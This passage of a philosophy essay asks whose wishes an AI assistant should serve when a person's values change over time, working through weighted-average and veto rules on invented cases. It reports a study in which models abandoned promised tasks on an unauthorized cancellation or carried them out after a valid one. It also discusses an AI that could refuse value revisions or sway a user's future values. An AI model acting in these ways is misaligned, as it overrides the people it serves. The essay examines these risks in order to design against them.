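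Pressure can also explain the earlier commitment. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who repeatedly asked an AI for permission in matters such as spending, dating and careers, and often adopted the commitments it prescribed as their own without thinking them through. If an AI had pushed Alice into her diet this way, her wish to give it up would count for more than her earlier commitment to it.

### The Russian and his wife

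Parfit's young Russian is a harder case. He signed away his land, and his wife promised never to let him take it back. When he asks her in middle age to break that promise, he is of sound mind and may have thought carefully about the request.

Most of us believe that someone of sound mind can always release us from a promise we made to them. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. But if you promised to withhold cigarettes from a friend who now begs for one, the begging doesn't release you, because addiction clouds your friend's judgement. Nor could Odysseus release his crew from their promise to keep him tied to the mast while the Sirens' song clouded his.

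The Russian's judgement is clear. Parfit argues that if his wife accepts the usual view of promises, she can think she is still bound only if she regards the young man he once was as gone, so that her promise is like one made to someone who has died.

The problem with this reading is that if the middle-aged owner is a different person, the young man gave away someone else's land, since he had not yet inherited it. Separating the two more sharply gives the wife a stronger reason to be loyal to the young man, but it also weakens his right to decide what happens to the estates.

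Parfit also accepts that no fixed criteria determine when a new self begins. He relies on people being sincere, and notes that nobody would believe a bank robber who blamed this morning's robbery on a past self. A wife who has lived with her husband for decades may be able to judge this honestly. But if an AI could declare Ana replaced whenever she disagreed with an old plan, it could make any of her commitments irrevocable.

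The wife can be loyal to the young man without giving him the final say. She might insist that her husband reread what he wrote, visit the peasants who expected the land, and wait six months before deciding. An AI could be loyal to an earlier Ana in the same way. The designer could also avoid the wife's predicament by having the AI make its commitments to Ana "and all of her later selves", wording Parfit suggests for promises, so that a later Ana would be one of the people who could release the AI from them.

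*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) applies the story of Odysseus to AI. It proposes that people should be able to revise an AI's values, but that the AI should refuse some revisions from people whose surroundings have predictably captured them. The proposal is easiest to accept when the capture is temporary, because Odysseus can confirm he is glad of the ropes once his ship has passed the Sirens. The Russian may never return to his old ideals, and a patient with advanced dementia can't look back on an old directive, so nobody can check in the same way whether binding them was right.

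### Do past desires still count?

Even if the younger person has no authority to bind the older one, their desires may still matter. Parfit separates desires that depend on their own persistence from desires that don't. If you want to swim when the moon rises, you probably want to do so only if you still feel like it then. But if you meet a stranger on a train and come to want her to succeed in her life's ambitions, you may want this even though you know you will soon forget her.

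When we expect to enjoy getting what we want, we often want it only if we will still have the desire then, since we would get no satisfaction from it otherwise. Other desires can be unconditional, even when they concern our own lives. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. He then lost the desire without coming to think less of poetry. If past desires count as much as present ones, he still had a strong reason to write poems after he no longer wanted to, which most people would find hard to believe.

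Parfit uses this result against the theory that it is rational to do whatever best fulfils your desires over your whole life. Its defenders must either accept the duty to write poems or admit that the time at which someone has a desire matters. According to Viganò's *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (2023), the philosopher Krister Bykvist answers that a past preference about the present counts only if present preferences support it.

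To apply this distinction to Ana, the AI can check her records from when she was 45 for why she wanted the reserve. If she looked forward to walking there, her desire was probably conditional on that interest and lapsed when she lost it. If she wanted the reserve because the birds had nowhere else to breed, her desire was probably unconditional. But even an unconditional desire doesn't authorize anyone to enforce it. Ana may have wanted the reserve to exist even if she stopped caring about it, but she never instructed anyone to build it even if she later told them to stop.

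### Promises to other people

Suppose that at 58 Ana also promised her niece £20,000 to train as a nurse, and the niece has given up her job to do so. At 62, Ana no longer cares. She could drop a private resolution by changing her mind, but only her niece can release her from this promise. The AI should therefore keep it on its list of Ana's obligations, whichever version of her it starts from, though this doesn't entitle the AI to pay the money against her will.

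AI systems often get this wrong. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, placed six models in simulated office chats. In each chat, the assistant promised a team member that it would do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room when the agenda was final. In most versions, someone then told it not to. Only that team member, or someone authorized by them or by company policy, could release the assistant from its promise.

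Without a stated policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the task in 89% of runs after a colleague cancelled it without authority, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Some of these tasks would have gone undone anyway, since the two models also failed to carry out 31% and 17% of the tasks that nobody had cancelled. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B often made the opposite mistake, carrying out the task in 69% of runs after the person it had promised told it not to. A one-paragraph policy largely corrected the two larger models but not the small one. Keeping a written record of commitments stopped four of the five models tested with it from carrying out validly cancelled tasks. For gpt-6-luna, adding the record to the policy raised the share of fully correct responses from 49% to 83%.

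The same rule would let Alice have her burger. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the person to whom an AI made a promise can always release the AI from it, and the assistant made its promise to Alice. Holding her to her diet would require a justified exception to this rule.

### Room for later selves

Viganò would limit such exceptions. She argues that the present self has more power than later selves only because it comes first, and that this doesn't entitle it to stop them from living by their own principles. The present self therefore has to protect whatever a later self would need to pursue any set of principles, such as health, education, an income and the freedom to think critically. A young athlete may train for a professional career, but should also get an education in case she later wants a different life. Viganò calls the later self's claim a right to an "open present" and thinks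 it justifies abandoning an earlier self's plans if one's core principles have changed.

By this standard, Alice's instruction is fine, since it protects her health and requires her to give up little. Spending part of Ana's savings on a reserve would also be fine, but spending all of them would leave her later selves without the money to do anything else.

One objection is that binding yourself is an exercise of autonomy. Joel Feinberg, whose idea of a child's right to an open future Viganò adapts, thought that an adult's present autonomy takes precedence over their probable future good. Someone who can't make a binding commitment also loses options, such as taking out a mortgage or stopping drinking with a friend's help. Viganò can accept many such commitments, because her theory allows long-term plans and lets other moral reasons outweigh its requirements. She and Feinberg would disagree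 more about the Russian, whose principles have changed. They could agree about Alice if she is only hungry, because hunger hasn't changed her principles.

### Self-binding directives for mania

Psychiatrists, lawyers and patients have discussed commitments like Alice's since the 1970s. A self-binding directive lets someone consent in advance to involuntary hospital admission and treatment in a future mental health crisis (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*). Such directives suit bipolar disorder because people often quickly lose the capacity to decide about treatment during an episode and then regain it (Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues, 2020, *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*). Gergel and Owen (2015) argue for them in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* on the grounds that someone who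 knows that mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage may prefer to let people they trust enforce treatment, even though this may be traumatic.

The best evidence of what patients think comes from a 2017 survey of the mailing list of Bipolar UK, a British charity. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* that 719 of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder (77%) thought self-binding directives were a good idea, while 10% rejected them. Of the 565 who gave usable reasons, 463 were in favour, and 89% of these said illness distorts their thinking. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 40% said their thinking when unwell was valid, and about half raised practical concerns about writing or applying a directive.

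These figures may overstate support. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people think the idea is a good one. But the supporters included people who had experienced coercion. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier report on the same survey, found that interest in self-binding was associated with having had compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. It also found that 88% of respondents wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64% hadn't done so.

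Some countries in Europe, North America and Australasia have begun to provide for these directives in law. The Netherlands has done so since 2008, and a judge there must authorize compulsory treatment under a directive. The main difficulty everywhere is timing, because a directive does the most good early in an episode, when the patient may still have the capacity to refuse treatment. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities opposes involuntary treatment altogether.

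Much less is known about whether the directives work. When Gergel and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2020, they found only ethical and legal analysis and three very small interview studies. Potthoff and colleagues later interviewed 17 patients, relatives and professionals and held a focus group with five researchers. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compared studies from three European countries that involved patients and other stakeholders. Such studies can show what people hope for and fear, but not whether those with a directive spend less time in hospital, lose less money or are glad of it afterwards. A designer can't yet cite psychiatry as proof that enforcing earlier wishes leaves people better off.

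### What an AI could safely enforce

Alice told her assistant to refuse "any" future request for unhealthy food. Taken literally, this instruction covers even her birthday cake, never expires, and gives her no way to cancel it if her doctor changes her diet. A better version might read: "For the next three months, don't order from burger or pizza places if I ask on the same day. I can cancel this with a week's notice, and my sister can cancel it at once."

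The scope is narrow enough that the assistant doesn't have to guess what counts as unhealthy. It also lets the assistant refuse to place an order, but not block her bank card or lecture her, and she can still walk to the burger bar.

The trigger is a request made on the same day, when temptation is strongest. A commitment about illness would need a trigger that other people can observe, such as three sleepless nights combined with unusual spending. Someone other than the AI should confirm that the trigger has occurred, preferably someone who gains nothing from the result.

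An expiry date protects Alice if her values drift and she forgets about the instruction. Renewing the instruction every three months shows that she still agrees with it, provided she has to renew it actively and the AI gains nothing from persuading her.

The notice period separates temptation from a change of mind. With the numbers used earlier, Alice prefers skipping the burger whenever it is more than six days away, so a week's notice is just long enough to stop her from cancelling the rule for a burger she craves tonight. If she has really changed her mind, she has to keep the rule for only one more week. Her sister can deal with emergencies and mistakes, but a commitment with greater consequences would need someone independent in that role.

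At 45, Ana decided to spend her savings on a reserve. She set the decision's scope, but no trigger, expiry date or way to revoke it. The AI should treat the decision as good evidence of what she valued, and perhaps as a reason to delay anything that would make the reserve impossible, but it shouldn't enforce the decision against her present wishes.

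## Combining several moments: weights, vetoes and a worked case

A designer could have the AI estimate how good each plan looks to Ana at 45, 62 and 75, instead of letting one version of her decide. The AI would then choose the plan that does best across all three ages.

Suppose there are four plans for Ana's savings, and the AI estimates how she would score each one out of 10 at each age. The scores here are invented. Ana at 75 is a forecast of her on the no-AI path. Ana at 62 sees some benefit in the move because it would now happen soon and her relatives could help her.

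| Plan | Ana at 45 | Ana at 62 | Ana at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the reserve | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Move near family | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Split the money | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Ana at 45 decides alone, the money goes to the reserve, but if Ana at 62 or 75 decides alone, she moves. Splitting the money between a smaller reserve and a cheaper home isn't her favourite plan at any age, but she never thinks it's worse than doing nothing.

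### A weighted average

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from a decision of his own. He had wondered for over a decade whether to adopt a child, and he expected that becoming a parent would change what he valued. He proposes that people in this position treat themselves as a group made up of their past, present and future selves, and decide on the group's behalf. The value of an option a is

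V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + …], summed over all outcomes s.

P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the person chooses a. U₁, U₂, … are the values the person's different selves give to that outcome, and the weights α₁, α₂, … add up to 1. The probabilities come from the present self, so the formula averages only values. For Ana, the AI would use today's land prices even when working out what she would have thought at 45.

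Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation work at 5. Police work would make her value conformity more, and she would then value the job at 10. Conservation work would leave her values as they are. If her past selves have no weight, her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, then police work is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation work is worth 5. She should therefore join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

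Aneri's choice of job also determines who will later judge it. In Ana's case, the same effect would give the AI an influence incentive. Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* discusses a similar problem with nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. If a nudge changes someone's values, their later approval is a poor test of whether the nudge was legitimate. Taking Ana's scores at 75 from the no-AI path avoids this problem.

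If Ana's three ages have equal weight, the reserve averages 5.00, the move 5.33, splitting 5.67 and doing nothing 4.00, so the AI splits the money.

### Weights that fall with distance

Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to the selves who are more closely connected to the present one. If Ana loses 3% of her remaining links each year, as in the earlier example, her weights at 45, 62 and 75 are 0.60, 1 and 0.67. A designer might also halve the weight of Ana at 62 because of her depression. Splitting still wins in both cases, but only just when her weight at 62 isn't halved:

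| Weights at 45, 62 and 75 | Reserve | Move | Split | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5.00 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 4.00 |
| 0.60, 1, 0.67 | 4.43 | 5.36 | 5.42 | 4.00 |
| 0.60, 0.50, 0.67 | 5.12 | 5.47 | 5.82 | 4.00 |

(The averages use unrounded weights.)

These weights still depend on a choice of age, because they measure connectedness from 62. If we measure from 45 instead, the weights are 1, 0.60 and 0.40, and the reserve beats splitting by 5.91 to 5.60. If we measure from 75, they are 0.40, 0.67 and 1, and the move wins by 6.06 to 5.83. So the same scores and the same 3% lead to three different plans, depending on the age we measure from.

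The AI could measure from Ana's current age and update the weights every year. It would then split the money when she is 62, but at 65 the move would be slightly ahead. It might buy land and sell it three years later, paying fees both times, although none of her scores had changed. Pettigrew accepts that weights of this kind can make people reverse their decisions and end up worse off, but he denies that this makes them irrational. Even if he is right, a designer has a practical reason to set the weights once, at activation.

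### What else could change the weights

Some philosophers would give Ana at 45 no weight. Pettigrew cites Richard Brandt, who thought it strange to decide anything based on what you wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the example of Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and stayed at home to practise and study when she would have liked to see her friends. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, but all that work has given her a chance to study physics. Pettigrew argues that because she benefits from her past selves' sacrifices, she must give their wishes some weight. She should give them more weight if the sacrifice was greater, but she has no such duty if the benefit was unjust or if her earlier selves expected to be repaid.

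If Ana went without holidays in her forties to save for the reserve, that would be a reason to give her more than 0.60 at that age. The reason would be weaker if she was mainly looking forward to walking there herself, because she would then have expected a reward.

Halving the weight given to Ana at 62 treats her scores as correct but less important. Another of Pettigrew's examples suggests that the scores themselves may be wrong. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill probably still has his old values but is too terrified to act on them. If depression has done something similar to Ana, the AI has misread her. Suppose she would score the reserve at 7 instead of 2 if her illness weren't hiding what she values. That change alone would make the reserve win under all three sets of weights in the table. So before anyone reduces the weight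 given to her scores, a doctor should help establish whether her values have changed or she just can't feel or act on them at the moment.

Pettigrew finds few rules of rationality that determine the weights. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, worry that this leaves the weights too unconstrained to guide a decision, and that using moral considerations to set them goes beyond what a theory of rational choice can settle. People deciding about their own lives can perhaps accept that freedom. But a company or relative setting Ana's weights should do so before seeing the scores, for the same reason that the test for an earlier date should be fixed in advance.

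### Do the scores share a scale?

Averaging also assumes that a 9 from Ana at 45 means more than an 8 from Ana at 75. These scores, or utilities, have no natural zero or unit. Pettigrew compares this to temperature, where we can't average a Celsius reading with a Fahrenheit one until we convert them to the same scale.

A simple solution is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew rejects this because a person doesn't value something more just because they have thought of a worse alternative. It would also change the result in Ana's case. At 62 her scores run only from 2 to 5, perhaps because she doesn't care much about anything, and the rule would stretch them to run from 0 to 1. With equal weights, moving would then average 0.67 and splitting 0.64, so Ana would move, even though her ranking of the plans at each age hasn't changed.

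Pettigrew's own solution is to have people compare differences. Ana at 75 might say that she values the move more than she did at 62, and that the increase equals the gap she felt at 62 between the move and the reserve. At 62 she scored the move 5 and the reserve 2, a gap of 3, so her score for the move at 75 is 5 + 3 = 8. A second comparison of this kind would fix the rest of her scale.

This requires a good memory of how much she used to care. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that people have one, since someone may remember that childbirth hurt but not how the pain felt. They add that faulty memory is a problem for other theories of decision too. Ana's case is harder because the 75-year-old making the comparison exists only in the AI's model, so an error in the forecast could distort both her scores and the scale.

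Multiplying the scores avoids part of the problem. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) describes an AI that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food. It then multiplies all the counts, as though each friend at each of those times were a separate person. A plan that badly neglects anyone at any of those times therefore gets a low score.

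For Ana, the products are 9 × 2 × 4 = 72 for the reserve, 120 for the move, 168 for splitting and 64 for doing nothing. Doubling all of Ana's scores at 45 would double every product and leave the order the same, so the units don't matter. But moving the zero point can change the order. If we score each plan by how much it improves on doing nothing, splitting gets 2 × 0 × 3 = 0, because Ana at 62 gains nothing from it.

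### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule, ParetoUD, that needs neither weights nor a shared scale. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A plan π has it if

EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing, θ) for every state of mind θ the person could reach,

where EU is the total score that the person in state θ would expect the plan to have. Each self compares the plan with doing nothing on its own scale, and any self can block it. From the plans that pass, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing plan is at least as good for every self and better for one.

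At 62, Ana scores the reserve 2 and doing nothing 4, so she blocks the reserve. At 45, she scores the move 3 and doing nothing 4, so she blocks the move. Splitting the money passes because she scores it 6 at 45, 4 at 62 and 7 at 75, and an option is allowed to tie with doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes too, but she scores splitting higher at 45 and 75 and the same at 62, so the AI splits the money.

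Carroll and colleagues favour the rule because every other objective they compare can leave at least one of a person's selves worse off than if the AI had never existed. The rule's weakness is that it often allows only inaction, as it does for both Bob, whom the AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, whom it could encourage to exercise. Carroll and colleagues reply that if an AI can't do anything clearly good by everyone's standards, we should perhaps ask whether to build it at all.

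In Ana's case, splitting passes only because of a tie. If her score for it at 62 were 3.9, the AI would have to leave her money in the bank. The rule also gives a veto to every self she could reach. There are many more than three, and including them can only add vetoes. One of them is the Ana who loses money to a swindler at 66 and afterwards wants her savings locked away. She would probably block splitting, although the AI could easily prevent the fraud.

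A worse baseline causes the opposite problem. Suppose inflation is reducing the value of her savings, so she scores doing nothing at 3, 2 and 3. The other three plans would then all pass. They are also all Pareto efficient, because each either beats the others at some age or is a compromise between them. The AI would still need another way to choose.

The designer could take away the veto of Ana at 62 because she is ill. The move would still fail, but the reserve and splitting would both pass, and the rule again wouldn't choose between them. Deciding who has a veto is therefore much like deciding who has a weight of zero.

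### Caring about who you become

At 45, Ana might dislike the move partly because she doesn't want to become someone who no longer cares about wildlife. Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that such preferences matter a great deal, because being committed to a cause includes wanting to stay committed to it. But these preferences can also change.

His example is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and come to love banking. As an artist, he scores his present life at 0.8 and the banker's life, including the banker's values, at 0.3. As a banker, he would score his new life at 1. If we judge each life by the values of the person living it, the change raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, and his wish to remain someone who loves art is given no weight. If we judge everything by his values as an artist, we keep applying those values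 to him even after he has abandoned them.

Voorhoeve thinks an average combines both faults. Suppose the man has an artist's values for 30 years and a banker's for 10, and we weight them by how long he holds them. Evening classes in art appreciation could then count as good for the banker, even if he sees no point in them. Asking people which preferences they would like to have doesn't help either. As Strohmaier and Messerli point out, their answer may also change, so we would still have to decide when to ask.

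Pettigrew's weights don't have to depend on how long someone held a value, so he could give the artist very little weight. That would reduce one fault by making the other worse. But an AI may not need a perfect measure of a person's welfare. Carroll and colleagues note that people generally manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

Voorhoeve suggests replacing preferences as the measure with a list of things that people with different values recognize as good. The list would include health, leisure, wealth, time with family and friends, success in one's main projects, and the conditions people need to keep or develop the values they want. It could help the AI rule out plans that leave Ana poor or isolated. It is less helpful for choosing between a reserve and a home, because someone would have to decide how to weigh a successful project against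 time with family.

### How easily the answer changes

Splitting beats moving by 3 points at 45 and loses by 1 point at 62 and at 75. It therefore has the higher average whenever Ana at 45 has more than a quarter of the total weight. Her share is 33% with equal weights and 34% when the designer halves her weight at 62, but with connectedness weights alone it is just 26%. The lead of 0.05 points in that case disappears after any one of these changes:

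- she loses 4% of her links a year instead of 3%, which puts the move ahead by 5.37 to 5.32;
- at 62 she scores splitting at 3.8 instead of 4, which also means that it fails the veto;
- at 75 she scores the move at 8.2 instead of 8.

Nobody can measure a person's values that precisely. Suppose the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of half a point. The chance that splitting is actually better than moving would then be about 55% with connectedness weights and about 80% with either of the other two sets.

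The scores also depend on splitting being a workable compromise. If half the money buys a site too small for rare birds to survive, Ana at 45 might score splitting at 4 instead of 6. Splitting's average with equal weights would then fall to 5.00, and the move would win.

The result also depends on which possible future selves are included. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Anne, who is choosing between travelling and settling down with a child. With weights of 0.1 for her past self, 0.6 for her present self and 0.3 for her future self, travelling wins by 1.6 to 1.4. They then add a second possible future Anne, who would score settling down at 5, and divide the future weight equally between the two. This raises the score for settling down to 1.85, and it wins. But if the second future Anne has only a 10% chance of existing and gets 10% of the future weight, settling down scores 1.49 and travelling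 wins again. The weight given to each possible future self should therefore reflect how likely that self is to exist.

Even the level of detail used to describe the outcomes can matter. Pettigrew imagines that he always values adopting a girl called Sophie at 2, compared with 1 for not adopting. When he distinguishes between an introverted and an extroverted Sophie, the value of adopting drops to 0, because his selves at different times disagree strongly about which would be better. He proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail that adding more wouldn't change any self's score. For Ana, "move near family" should at least specify whether her family is likely to stay there.

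### A procedure that a reviewer can check

The designer can't avoid these choices but can make them visible:

1. Before scoring any plans, record the anchor date, the evaluating self, any weights, and the reasons for choosing them. Record the evidence for each score afterwards.
2. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable dates and weights, and with each score a little higher and lower.
3. If the same plan wins every time, carry it out, subject to the person's usual right to refuse.
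4. If different plans win, choose steps that can be undone, or ask the person.

A reviewer with these records can repeat the calculations and see whether a different date would have changed the result. The range of dates has to be reasonable, since a designer could always produce disagreement by including Ana at age four, or hide it by testing only ages 61, 62 and 63. For Ana, the range should include at least one date before her illness and one forecast in which she has recovered.

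Ana's results favor the reserve, the move or splitting, depending on the date and the weights, so the AI shouldn't put all her savings into any one of them yet. But at every age she thinks splitting is at least as good as doing nothing, which supports small steps toward splitting. The AI could suggest renting a flat near her family for six months instead of buying a house. It could also suggest paying the landowner for an option, which is the right to buy the site later at an agreed price.

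Keeping plans reversible costs money. If the option costs £2,000 and Ana never uses it, she loses the money. The AI should compare that expense with the consequences of a mistake, such as losing the only suitable site or selling a house a year after buying it.

The AI should also ask Ana, the only one of the three who can answer. Someone who gains nothing from the result should ask her on several different days, and again if treatment helps. They could show her the table and ask which scores look wrong. If she says the reserve deserves a 7 after all, the AI should rerun the calculations before the option expires.
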